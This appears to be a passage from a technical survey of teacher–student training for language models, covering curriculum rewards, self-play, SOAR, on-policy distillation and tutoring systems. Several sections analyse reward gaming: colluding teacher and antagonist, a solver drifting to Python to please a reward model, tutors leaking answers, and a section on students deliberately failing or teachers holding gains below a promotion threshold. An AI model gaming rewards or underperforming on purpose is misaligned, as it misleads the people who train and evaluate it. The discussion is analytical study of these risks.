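The table applies these rewards to five tasks. The second student's pass rates are assumed for illustration. The numbers should be compared within a column, because a teacher's training depends on which of its tasks earns more.

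| Task | Student's pass rate | Second student's pass rate | Difficulty, 1 − *p* | Difficulty, but 0 if *p* = 0 | Moderate difficulty, *p*(1 − *p*) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but too hard for the student | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Partly learned | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
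| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Only regret distinguishes impossible tasks from those that are merely too hard, or ambiguous tasks from partly learned ones. The other rewards depend only on the student's pass rate, so they can't distinguish tasks with the same pass rate. But regret favours tasks that the student always fails, and a student that learns only from its own correct answers may learn nothing from them. Regret also depends on having a good second student. If both students fail a solvable maze, the teacher gets no reward for it and has no reason to set similar ones.

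In practice, PAIRED has each student try a maze several times and subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the reward less noisy, but it would also reward the teacher when the antagonist gets lucky. On the ambiguous task in the table, an antagonist with four attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time, so the average regret would be 0.44 instead of zero. This would matter more for short written answers than it does in a maze, where a lucky guess isn't enough to find the goal.

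The teacher and the antagonist both receive the regret as their reward, so they are designed to cooperate. The main theoretical result requires this cooperation. If the two act together as well as possible against the protagonist, and the protagonist responds as well as it can, then the protagonist will have the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues note that training several agents at once may never reach such a state.

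The teacher and antagonist could in principle game the reward together. If the teacher always put the goal in the same corner and the antagonist learned to head straight there, the antagonist would outscore the protagonist without being any better at navigation. The protagonist trains on the same mazes and would probably learn to do the same, but it would learn little else in the meantime. The maze results give no sign that this happened.

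Regret also doesn't measure whether a task is relevant. In *GACL*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use regret to train simulated robots, and point out that a teacher free to invent obstacle courses may produce ones the robot will never meet. Their system sometimes replaces the teacher's choice with a reference task from the setting where the robot will eventually work. The teacher also keeps a record of earlier tasks and results. Success rates were 6.8% higher than with the best earlier method for a wheeled robot and 6.1% higher for a four-legged one.

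### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

Whether a teacher and student have conflicting interests depends on how the teacher's reward changes as the student improves. If the teacher's reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the student's pass rate and average reward, their interests are completely opposed because any gain for the student is an equal loss for the teacher. If the teacher's reward is *p*(1 − *p*), their interests are mixed. The teacher's reward rises from 0.16 to 0.24 when the pass rate on a task rises from 20% to 40%, but falls from 0.24 to 0.16 when the pass rate rises from 60% to 80%. Their interests are shared when the teacher's reward is the student's improvement, as in *Sherpa*.

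Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, show what can happen when interests are opposed and no verifier is available. They use one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to write instructions and to follow them. If *q* is an instruction, *a* is an answer and *R*(*q*, *a*) is the answer's score, the game is

min over challenger, max over solver: average of *R*(*q*, *a*)

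For each instruction, the solver writes a group of answers, and a separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, scores them. The solver tries to maximize the average score, *V*, and the challenger tries to minimize it. The challenger's reward is −*V*, so the two agents' rewards cancel out.

The easiest way for the teacher to get bad answers is to write nonsense. Kuba and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but training still degenerated in some experiments. With one reward model, the solver started answering most instructions in Python code, which scored well even where it was unhelpful.

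Their remedy was to give the agents something in common. A frozen copy of the original model judges each exchange by seven yes-or-no criteria. Two concern the instruction, such as whether it is clear, and five concern the answer. The solver's reward becomes its ordinary score plus this quality score, and the challenger's becomes

−*V* + *V*_Q

where *V*_Q is the average quality score for that instruction. The challenger still gains from low ordinary scores, but it loses if the exchange stops making sense. Kuba and colleagues say that with this change training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

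GPT-4o compared the models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval with those of the original model. Because ties are possible, the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself. The purely competitive version won 40.1%, the version with the quality score 40.6%, and a model trained on existing instructions 40.9%. The gap between the first two was wider when training started from that last model instead, with the competitive version winning 40.0% and the version with the quality score 43.1%. However, the version with the quality score did worse on Koala, the part of the benchmark made up of questions typical of chatbot users.

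The published examples show the kind of task a challenger sets when it is rewarded for difficulty. After 1,000 updates, it asked for step-by-step instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. The solver called this close to impossible but still offered a design. The quality score does not measure whether an answer is true, and the solver wrongly claimed that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The true figure is about 11 times.

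### SOAR, which rewards measured progress

Sundaram and colleagues built a system called SOAR that rewards the teacher for improving the student's results on real problems. They start with a model that has stopped learning. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt each problem from three collections of competition mathematics 128 times, and kept only the problems it never solved. Training directly on such problems achieves little because correct answers are rare. They split the problems in half between a training set and a held-out test set. MATH supplied 359 problems for training and 360 for testing, and HARP supplied 714 for each.

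The teacher and the student start as copies of this model. The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its task is to write easier ones that help the student towards them, and it learns which of these work only from the student's later results. In simplified notation, the objective has two levels:

maximise over the teacher: average of *R*(*θ*′(*X*))

where *θ*′(*X*) = the student's weights after reinforcement learning on *X*

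Here *X* is a set of questions written by the teacher, and *R* is the trained student's accuracy on the hard problems. Exact optimisation would mean tracing how each change in the teacher affects every step of the student's training, which takes a lot of computation. SOAR instead runs the student's training and treats the result as a reward.

One step of the teacher's training works like this:

1. The teacher writes question-and-answer pairs, and SOAR divides them into sets of 64. It discards badly formatted pairs but does not check whether the answers are right.
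2. Four copies of the student train separately on each set. Each makes ten updates.
3. The trained copies and the original student answer 64 problems drawn from the hard training set. The reward for a question set is the average change in accuracy.
4. The teacher's algorithm compares each set's reward with the average of the other sets in its group, and makes the questions in the better sets more likely.

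Suppose four sets of questions change the student's accuracy by 3, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points. The best set's change is 2.67 points above the average of the other three (0.33), so each of its 64 questions gets an advantage of +2.67. Some of those questions may have been useless, and only many repetitions can separate them from the good ones.

After each step, SOAR returns the student to its earlier weights unless the recent average reward exceeds 0.01, which is one percentage point, or less than one extra problem out of 64. When it does, SOAR promotes a trained copy of the student, and later question sets must improve on that copy. SOAR chooses the copy with the median gain among those trained on the best question set, so that a lucky run is less likely to decide the choice. It saves the sets that led to promotions as "promotion questions". No run had more than four promotions, so each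 saved collection has only 128 to 256 questions.

Sundaram and colleagues gave the questions to fresh students, along with the hard training problems, to test whether the questions were useful in themselves. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that students solved in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32). The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP |
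|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 questions from a difficulty-rewarded teacher | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| Hard problems and 128 questions from a SOAR teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's promotion questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH questions | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |

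Sundaram and colleagues report that the promotion questions raised scores by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP over direct training. On HARP, they did about as well as 128 real questions from MATH. They also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that was not used to train the teachers. Direct training scored 6.9% there, while adding the promotion questions from MATH raised the score to 10.6% and adding those from HARP raised it to 12.0%.

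The student still nearly always fails these problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 1.7% of the MATH problems after training on the promotion questions, compared with 0.5% after direct training. The trained teacher taught better than the original model but was no better at solving the hard problems.

### Variety and wrong answers

The comparison with the difficulty-rewarded teacher comes closest here to a direct test of the two rewards, because that teacher's training followed the same procedure as SOAR except for the reward, which was zero for questions the student never solved. Its students did worse on average, and their results varied much more. One of the three difficulty-rewarded teachers wrote questions that helped students little or not at all on any of the three collections, while the others were quite effective. On MATH, the ranges of results for the two rewards overlap.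 The evidence that the difficulty reward is unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always leads to less learning, but even the evidence of unreliability comes from only three teachers.

A likely reason is loss of variety. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a collection of text contains. For 128 questions, the untrained teacher scored 34.9, the SOAR teachers scored 32.0 (MATH) and 34.7 (HARP), and the difficulty-rewarded teachers scored 10.8. The variety of the questions fell as the difficulty reward rose smoothly during training. A teacher can satisfy a difficulty reward with many versions of one suitably hard question. SOAR rewards the teacher for the student's results on real problems, and 64 versions of one question would probably improve those results less than a varied set would, so the teacher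 has some reason to vary its questions.

Sundaram and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the answers in SOAR's questions, and it judged that only 32.8% of the promotion questions had a fully correct solution. The difficulty-rewarded teachers' questions scored higher, at 55.5%, but students learned less from them. About 65% of the promotion questions were well posed (complete and solvable), compared with 54% of the untrained teacher's.

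Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck student, the structure of a question matters more than a correct answer. Their results show that a student can learn even when most of the answer key is wrong. But the two kinds of teacher also differed greatly in the variety of their questions. The experiments also did not compare the same questions with wrong and corrected answers, so correct answers might have made SOAR's questions better still. The students earned a small reward for presenting an answer in the right format, but those trained only on hard problems earned it too, so it doesn't explain the difference.

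Training the teacher made good questions more common, but the untrained model could already write them. Some students that practised on the untrained model's questions did as well as SOAR's students, though results varied more on MATH. On OlympiadBench, the two groups' learning curves largely overlapped.

### The cost of measuring progress

Each SOAR run used 32 high-end graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 processor-hours, to train a teacher for a student with three billion weights. Training one student afterwards took about 96 processor-hours. Nearly all the extra computation comes from the reward, since scoring a single group of four question sets requires 16 short training runs, while a difficulty reward needs only a batch of answers.

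Sundaram and colleagues tested whether direct training would improve as much if given more computation. Sampling four times as many answers to each hard problem raised its MATH score from 9.6% to 12.4%, compared with 18.9% for SOAR. But SOAR's teacher training alone takes 16 to 20 times as much computation as an ordinary student run, so the comparison was probably unequal. SOAR also needs hard problems with known answers. All the experiments used one small model and one subject, so it is unclear how the computation required and the benefit would change with a larger student.

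*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains teachers to write mathematics problems, code puzzles and software-engineering tasks that a student sometimes solves. Even measuring a pass rate can take a lot of computation when each attempt means working through a software repository, so the method replaces the student's attempts during the teacher's training with a "probe reward" that takes less. But the teacher is again optimising a proxy for difficulty, which is itself a proxy for learning.

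### Whether a student could gain by failing

If the teacher adapts to the student, the student can partly influence its own lessons. The student could in principle do badly on purpose to keep the tasks easy and collect more reward later.

The training methods described here do little to encourage a student to give wrong answers on purpose. They compare answers to the same question, so a deliberately wrong answer earns less than a correct one and gets no credit for making later questions easier. In Language Self-Play, one model fills both roles, and the challenger gains when the solver fails. But the algorithm applies the challenger's reward only to the words of the instruction and the solver's reward only to those of the answer. SOAR's student is rewarded for its answers to the teacher's questions, not for its change in accuracy on the hard problems, and it loses what it has learned after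 each step unless SOAR promotes it.

This reasoning covers only what the training directly reinforces, so a model that had learned elsewhere to hold back could still underperform. Neither Kuba and colleagues nor Sundaram and colleagues tested for deliberate failure.

In SOAR, a promotion makes the teacher's later rewards harder to earn, because new question sets must beat a higher standard. In one HARP run, the teacher's rewards rose until a promotion at about step 27, then dropped, and the next promotion came at about step 86. A teacher that planned ahead could collect more reward in total by keeping the student's gains just below the threshold for promotion. SOAR's algorithm doesn't reward this, because it compares only question sets from the same step.

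## Teaching by demonstrating and correcting

If a teacher only sets tasks and the student never solves any, the teacher can only set something easier. A teacher that can do the task itself can also correct the student's attempt or write a solution for the student to copy.

### Copying finished solutions

The student learns to copy the teacher through supervised fine-tuning, which often works well for short answers. Long tasks are harder because the demonstrations only cover situations the teacher got into. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, an agent has up to 50 turns to complete a task such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it away. A student that chooses well on 98% of turns gets through 50 turns without a mistake only 36% of the time. After a mistake, it may be in the wrong room holding a fork. No demonstration shows what to do there, because the teacher never picked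 up the fork, so another mistake becomes more likely.

Imitation learning researchers knew about this problem well before the current language models. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the learner act and repeatedly asks an expert what the expert would do in the situations the learner has reached. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat their method for language models as a descendant of DAgger.

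### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to every token (a word or a piece of one). The student writes a complete attempt. At each position in it, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, given what the student had written up to that point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student's current behaviour, or policy.

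Most of these systems minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If *S*(*x*) and *T*(*x*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *x*, then at one position

reverse KL = Σₓ *S*(*x*) log(*S*(*x*)/*T*(*x*))

This is zero if the two agree, and it grows as the student puts more probability on tokens the teacher considers unlikely.

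Suppose the student is holding the mug and only two tokens are possible, "open" and "heat". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) = 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53

If training brings the student to 0.5 for each token, it falls to 0.09.

To save computation, many systems look only at the token the student wrote and use log *T* − log *S* as its advantage. Here "open" would get −0.98 and become less likely, and "heat" would get +1.25. Unlike GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, on-policy distillation gives each token its own, even when every attempt in the group fails.

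Reverse KL weights each token in the sum by the student's probability, while forward KL uses the teacher's. If the teacher is evenly split between two tokens and the student always writes the first, the reverse divergence is 0.69 and the forward one is infinite. If the teacher always writes the first and the student is evenly split, the reverse divergence is infinite and the forward one is 0.69. Reverse KL therefore gives a small penalty to a student that uses only one of the teacher's options, and a heavy one to a student that writes things the teacher never would. This suits a small student that can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write.

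In the basic method, the teacher's weights never change, but what it teaches depends on what the student writes, so the loop is partly closed. Several 2026 designs close it further.

### Teachers and other models' mistakes

The method assumes that the teacher can give sound guidance in the middle of an attempt it would never have made. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Survo, a number puzzle, where this assumption fails. After the student made an early error, the teacher repeatedly split its probability for the next word between "Wait", which would begin a correction, and words like "So", which would continue the error. The training signal pushed the student towards both, and the rest of the text the student trained on was still a wrong solution.

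Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, found that teachers can be much less accurate when they continue a student's partial answer than when they solve the problem from scratch, even if they take over early. Their system, Prep-OPD, first trains the teacher to do this better:

1. The untrained student answers mathematics problems, and the system cuts its answers off at various points.
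2. The teacher continues each partial answer without changing what is already there. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer is right.
3. The teacher's weights are then frozen and the student's training begins. The teacher takes over for a limited stretch when its own most likely next token signals second thoughts and no such token is among the student's five most likely. It then scores every token of the joint text.

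The table shows average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics tests. The students have 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and the teacher has 4 billion.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 | 22.51 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (GRPO) | 24.39 | 30.75 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 27.41 | 39.37 |
| Distillation with takeovers, ordinary teacher | 29.64 | 45.35 |
| Distillation with takeovers, prepared teacher | 30.80 | 47.65 |

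The larger student trained with the prepared teacher scored about 17 points higher than one trained with reinforcement learning alone (GRPO), though the GRPO student had no stronger model to learn from. Most of the improvement over standard distillation came from the takeovers, which added about six points for the larger student. Preparing the teacher added another 2.3 points, and Ma and colleagues found a similar advantage when they repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The ordinary teacher had also been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, but always from the start of a problem.

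The teacher's preparation used only partial answers from the untrained 1.7B student, and the teacher was not updated as that student improved. The smaller student also benefited, although none of the partial answers came from it. The teacher may have learned a fairly general skill of continuing a weaker model's work, which would reduce the need to repeat the preparation.

### When to take over

Yang and colleagues have the teacher take over at a fixed point. Their student attempts each problem eight times and works alone in six of those attempts. In the other two, the student writes an opening, the teacher continues for up to 4,096 tokens, and the student finishes. Reinforcement learning uses the results of all eight attempts, and a KL term also trains the student on the text the teacher wrote.

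That extra term matters because giving the student a good opening is not enough. In an earlier experiment on Survo, the student was given the opening of a correct solution to complete. It made little progress, presumably because it was learning to continue good openings but not to write them. Training it on the openings as well raised its rewards.

On a version of Minesweeper, students whose teacher took over after 512 tokens later solved 19.25% of puzzles on their own. They solved 14.81% when the teacher wrote the opening and 12.50% when it waited for 2,048 tokens, which often left too little room to finish. When Yang and colleagues replaced the student's short opening with one by the teacher, the student did substantially worse, so the benefit seems to come from the teacher responding to the student's own reasoning. With the best settings, students averaged 35.6% on three kinds of logic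 puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved. The best rival method averaged 19.5%, and reinforcement learning alone made limited progress.

The teacher in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention* steps in at random, with a probability that depends on how much the two models disagree. The student proposes its next action, and for each token in it the system computes the ratio *r* = *T*/*S* and the score

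*g* = *r* − 1 − log *r*

If the average score over the action is *s*, the teacher replaces the whole action with probability

*s*/(1 + *s*)

In the mug example, a student that writes "open" gets a score of 0.36, and the teacher steps in 26% of the time. If the student writes "heat", the score is 1.25 and the teacher steps in 55% of the time. The score is higher for "heat", even though the teacher prefers it, because the score measures disagreement and the student had thought "heat" unlikely. Stepping in here changes little, because the teacher will usually write "heat" as well. The score averaged over the student's choices is 0.53, which equals the reverse KL. As the student comes to agree with the teacher, the scores fall and the teacher steps in less often, without a schedule.

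The teacher's own tokens need a correction, because reverse KL should weight each token by how likely the student is to write it. The system multiplies each teacher token's contribution by *S*/*T*, so a "heat" written by the teacher gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Without this correction, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on ScienceWorld, a text game of simple experiments, fell from 27.5% to 21.5%.

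Before training, the same student succeeded in 6.3% of ScienceWorld tasks. Standard distillation from a teacher with four billion weights raised this to 17.1%, and random takeovers raised it to 27.5%, slightly above the teacher's own 26.1%. On one type of ALFWorld task, standard distillation lowered the student's success rate from 36.1% to 22.2%, while random takeovers raised it to 73.7%. These figures show that standard distillation can hurt performance on long tasks, but Liu and colleagues mainly compare forms of distillation, so it is less clear how much their method adds to what reinforcement learning could do alone.

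### Withdrawing the teacher

A teacher can hold the student back if it keeps teaching for too long. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 1.5 billion weights on ALFWorld and paired it with a series of increasingly capable students, each twice its size. Each student trained for 15 updates, once with reinforcement learning alone and once with distillation added. Distillation helped less as the student's success rate approached the teacher's, and it hurt when the student was ahead.

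Their method, Gap-Adaptive Teacher Scheduling or GATS, ties the teacher's influence to this gap:

loss = GRPO loss + *λ* × distillation loss

*λ* = max(1 − *M*_S/*M*_T, 0)

*M*_T is the teacher's success rate at the end of its own training, and *M*_S is the student's average over its last five updates. If the teacher's rate is 60%, a student at 15% trains with *λ* = 0.75 and a student at 45% with *λ* = 0.25. When the student's average reaches 60%, GATS removes the teacher permanently and the student continues with reinforcement learning alone.

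The table gives average success rates (%) on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. All the teachers had first trained in the same environments with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher and student | Teacher itself | Reinforcement learning alone | With a fixed teacher weight | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teaching 7B | 40.89 | 52.97 | 39.11 | 64.84 |
| 1.5B teaching 14B | 40.89 | 61.93 | 40.94 | 66.30 |
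| 3B teaching 7B | 50.78 | 52.97 | 51.20 | 64.74 |

With a fixed weight, every student finished within two points of its teacher, which left the largest student 21 points below what it reached by itself. With GATS, the students used a small teacher to get started and then surpassed it, scoring 4 to 12 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

Training the small teacher takes additional computing time, but GATS still did better than GRPO when Huang and colleagues included it. With the 3B teacher and the same total computing time, the student's success rate during training on ALFWorld was 84.9% with GATS and 71.9% with GRPO.

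It is less certain that the weight needs to follow the gap. The researchers also tried reducing the weight steadily to zero over a fixed number of the 150 updates. Reducing it over 20 updates gave an average of 68.3% on three tests, close to the 69.7% of GATS, while 40 updates gave 59.6% and 60 gave 63.3%. This variation may partly reflect chance, because each score comes from one trained student, tested three times. The main advantage of GATS may be that nobody has to find the right schedule by trial and error.

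### A model that teaches itself

All these methods use a second model as the teacher. A model can also teach itself if one copy of it receives extra information, such as a worked solution or the error message from a failed program. The student copy sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher copy reads that answer along with the extra information, and its probabilities become the student's target. Training aims to make the student behave as though it had the extra information.

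How much this helps depends on the information. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, looked for a way to predict the benefit before training. Working at Tufa Labs in Zürich, they tested six set-ups on programming problems, from a control with no extra information to one that supplied feedback and a solution from another attempt. For each, they measured how much more accurate the self-teacher was than the student at the start. They then trained the student for 50 updates, while the self-teacher's weights slowly followed the student's. For Qwen3-8B, the results lay close to the line

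final gain = 1.492 × initial gap − 0.003

with an *R*² of 0.949, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore predicts a gain of about 14.6. The student can finish above the self-teacher's starting level because the self-teacher improves during training as well.

Measuring the gap takes far less computation than a training run, so developers could use it to discard unpromising kinds of feedback. The evidence is still thin, and the line for Qwen3-8B rests on six points. A second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, gave an even closer fit, with an *R*² of 0.996, but the published significance level implies only three points. Its slope was 0.663, so the same 10-point gap would predict a gain of about 7. Anyone working with a new model would need several complete training runs before they could use the line to predict the size of a gain, though the gap might still help them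 rank kinds of feedback. He et al. also found a good linear fit across four sizes of Qwen3, using one kind of extra information. All their tests used the same programming benchmark.

A self-teacher that sees the full solution could score almost 100% by copying it, so a high score wouldn't show much about what the student could learn. In *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher the final answer to each mathematics problem and varied how much of the reasoning it saw. A 1.7B-parameter student learned most when the self-teacher saw half of the reasoning. Showing all of it worked best for easy problems, and showing the smallest amount tested worked best for hard ones.

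Han and colleagues then trained a small controller to choose how much of the reasoning to show. Its reward depends partly on how far the student's distillation loss falls over later updates. Compared with always showing the full reasoning, the controller raised average scores on three competitions by 0.95 to 2.33 points, depending on the student's size.

A mathematical argument for this kind of restraint comes from Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*. They ask which teacher would move the student in the same direction as ideal reinforcement learning. One that does so has probabilities proportional to

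*S*(*x*) × exp(*A*(*x*)/*β*)

where *A*(*x*) is how much better than its average the student does after writing *x*, and *β* controls how close the teacher stays to the student. Suppose the student with the mug goes on to succeed 30% of the time after "open" and 80% of the time after "heat". Its average is 40%, so the two advantages are −0.1 and +0.4. With *β* = 0.5, the teacher should give "heat" a probability of about 0.40, twice the student's 0.20 but far from certainty. A self-teacher that was certain of "heat" might be relying on a shortcut the student can't see.

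In practice these advantages are unknown. The researchers' system, JOLT, trains one model in both roles, rewarding the teacher for correct answers and penalizing it for diverging from the student. The mathematical result holds only for a fixed student and an ideal teacher, so it doesn't guarantee that joint training will work. A version that also rewards the student directly beat GRPO by 4.2 points on the MATH benchmark, 3.0 on a coding benchmark and 9.9 on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated apps.

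### Whether the teacher has to be stronger

Self-teachers and the small teachers in GATS suggest that a teacher needn't be a more capable model, though the self-teacher has extra information and the GATS teachers had practised the tasks. The 7B student averaged 9.2% before training, so even the smallest teacher started far ahead of it. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a teacher that was slightly worse than the student overall.

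SWE-growth trains a student to repair software. One model, the injector, puts bugs into working programs, and the student makes four attempts to fix each bug. In a preliminary test with 63 bugs, the student failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on 3. It could learn through GRPO only from the other 13, where its results were mixed. A frozen teacher fixed 17 of the 47 at least once.

The system uses these differences task by task:

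1. If the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs. Software tests decide what counts as a success.
2. The student then tries the bugs again. GRPO uses those it now fixes some of the time but less often than the teacher.
3. The injector earns a reward for each valid bug that the student can use in either way, and training makes it more likely to write similar ones.

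The weak teacher was Qwen3.5-9B. Of 688 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real repair problems, it solved 192 and the untrained student solved 195. After one round of training, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. The student can learn from a teacher with a lower total because the two models fail on different tasks, so the teacher can solve some bugs that the student can't. The tests filter out the teacher's failures.

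The gain of 13 tasks is small, however, at 1.9% of the total. In the main experiments, scores typically varied by about one percentage point when Liang and colleagues repeated an evaluation. The count of 25 newly solved tasks also overstates the improvement, because a model that retries a long list will solve some tasks it missed before and miss some it had solved. With a stronger teacher, for example, the student solved 65 new tasks but failed 44 it had previously solved. The experiment suggests that a weaker teacher can help, but it would need repeating to establish this.

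Stronger teachers did not clearly help more. In the main version, which began with a short period of imitating the much larger Kimi K3, students with a teacher that scored 38.5% finished their second round at 31.7%, while those with a teacher that scored 51.2% finished at 31.1%. This difference is too small to show that the stronger teacher was worse.

The usual student began at 27.7%, and one that trained without a teacher reached 29.1%. The teacher's demonstrations seem to have mattered most early on. In the first round, reinforcement learning alone reached 28.5%, imitation alone 29.1%, and the two together 30.2%. In the second round, reinforcement learning alone reached 31.4%, close to the 31.7% that the full method reached from the same improved student. This fits GATS, where students needed the teacher mainly to get started.

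Imitation on a larger scale transferred less well to other kinds of task. A student that copied solutions to about 6,800 tasks reached 30.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but its score on a separate set of command-line tasks fell from 11.0% before training to 9.8%. The SWE-growth student reached 17.2% on the command-line tasks without practising on tasks of that kind.

### Use by large developers

Two large developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, published the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 technical reports that Liu and colleagues cite for on-policy distillation. According to a paper by He and colleagues, practical recipes often restrict the teacher to the student's model family or a similar size, because stronger teachers do not reliably produce better students. Researchers at ByteDance, Perplexity and NVIDIA wrote some of the studies described here, which shows interest at those companies but doesn't show that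 their products use the methods.

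## Teaching by advice, tutoring and saved skills

On-policy distillation needs access to the student's probabilities and weights, which many teachers don't have. The student may belong to another company, or it may be impossible to retrain. In those cases, the teacher can only observe what the student does and give it useful advice.

### Advice on a budget

Reinforcement learning researchers studied this kind of teaching long before the current language models. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained game-playing agent advise a beginner. The teacher watches each situation, or state, that the student reaches and may suggest an action, but only a fixed number of times. The student tries the suggested action and learns from the result, as it would from a lucky guess. The limit represents a human student's patience. They also note that too much advice could hold back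 a student that learns or perceives the game differently from the teacher.

The simplest rule is to give all the advice at the start, when the student knows least. But some moments matter more than others. In Pac-Man, a wrong turn next to a ghost can end the game, while a wrong turn in an empty corridor costs little. The teacher can tell these apart using its Q-values, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. The importance of a state is

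*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

and the teacher gives advice only when this reaches a threshold. If it expects 900 more points after turning left and 400 after turning right, the importance is 500. If it expects 900 and 880, the importance is only 20, and it saves its advice for later.

The formula works best when the teacher has finished training, because its estimates may be wrong before then. It also ignores the student, which may have been about to make the advised move anyway. Torrey and Taylor therefore tried two more rules. In one, the student announces its move and the teacher corrects only mistakes. In the other, the teacher predicts the move from the student's recent behaviour. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a slope, the student has three moves to choose from, and the teacher could expect to predict only about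 half its choices correctly. More examples would normally help, but the student has changed since the older ones were recorded.

Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Teachers could also help students whose learning method or description of the game differed from the teacher's. Later researchers let students ask for advice. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), the student also learns to imitate the teacher from past advice, so it can reuse that advice without drawing further on its advice budget.

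All this assumes an expert is available. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studied teammates that are both still learning and may each know something the other doesn't. An agent decides whether to ask for advice based on its own observation and Q-values. Its teammate sees the same observation and both agents' Q-values for it, and can suggest an action. Without advice, the agent chooses for itself.

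In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei and colleagues reward an agent for teaching according to the other agent's learning progress. To train the advising, their algorithm repeatedly has the agents learn the task from scratch over many episodes while exchanging advice. SOAR later used a similar method, with one training run nested inside another. Omidshafiei and colleagues report that their agents learned faster than with earlier teaching methods, and learned to coordinate in tasks where those methods failed.

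### Tutors that give away the answer

A language model tutor can explain as well as suggest actions, and the obvious reward is again the student's improvement. But if the student is tested on the problem they have just discussed and can still read the conversation, the tutor can get a high reward by stating the answer. An earlier system, TutorRL, tested students this way and needed a separate penalty for giving answers away. Stating the answer could then raise the reward but also incur the penalty, so the quality of the teaching depended on the balance between the two.

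*Sherpa* and a second system, EDUARDO, deal with this differently. Both train the tutor and leave the student's weights frozen. The student therefore learns only in the sense that it can read useful text during the test, and the designers have to decide which text it may keep.

*Sherpa* tests the student on the same problem, with the accepted part of the conversation still in view. Only the baseline score is measured without the conversation. To stop the tutor from giving the answer away, a checker model looks for any number or arithmetic in its message that equals the correct answer. If the answer is 84, the checker blocks both "84" and "12 × 7", and the tutor gets a scripted complaint. "Now multiply those two numbers" is still allowed. The test therefore measures whether the student can finish this problem with most of the work in view, which is easier than solving a new problem alone.

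A second filter gives the simulated students different needs. For example, one needs to see a single step demonstrated, and another needs two approaches compared. The filter blocks messages that don't suit the student and returns a complaint about what was missing. Telling the student model to have these needs did not work well, because it often complained but kept solving the problem.

The tutor was Qwen3-8B and the student was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On 528 problems, with seven types of student, the student's average accuracy was 36% unaided, 48.6% with an untrained tutor and 69.0% with the trained one. TutorRL's method reached 52.7%. Part of the improvement came from an increase in the share of messages that passed the filters, from 44.6% to 57.4%. The messages also became more useful. After one accepted message, the student's accuracy rose 24.7 points above its unaided level with the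 trained tutor, compared with 4.1 points with the untrained one.

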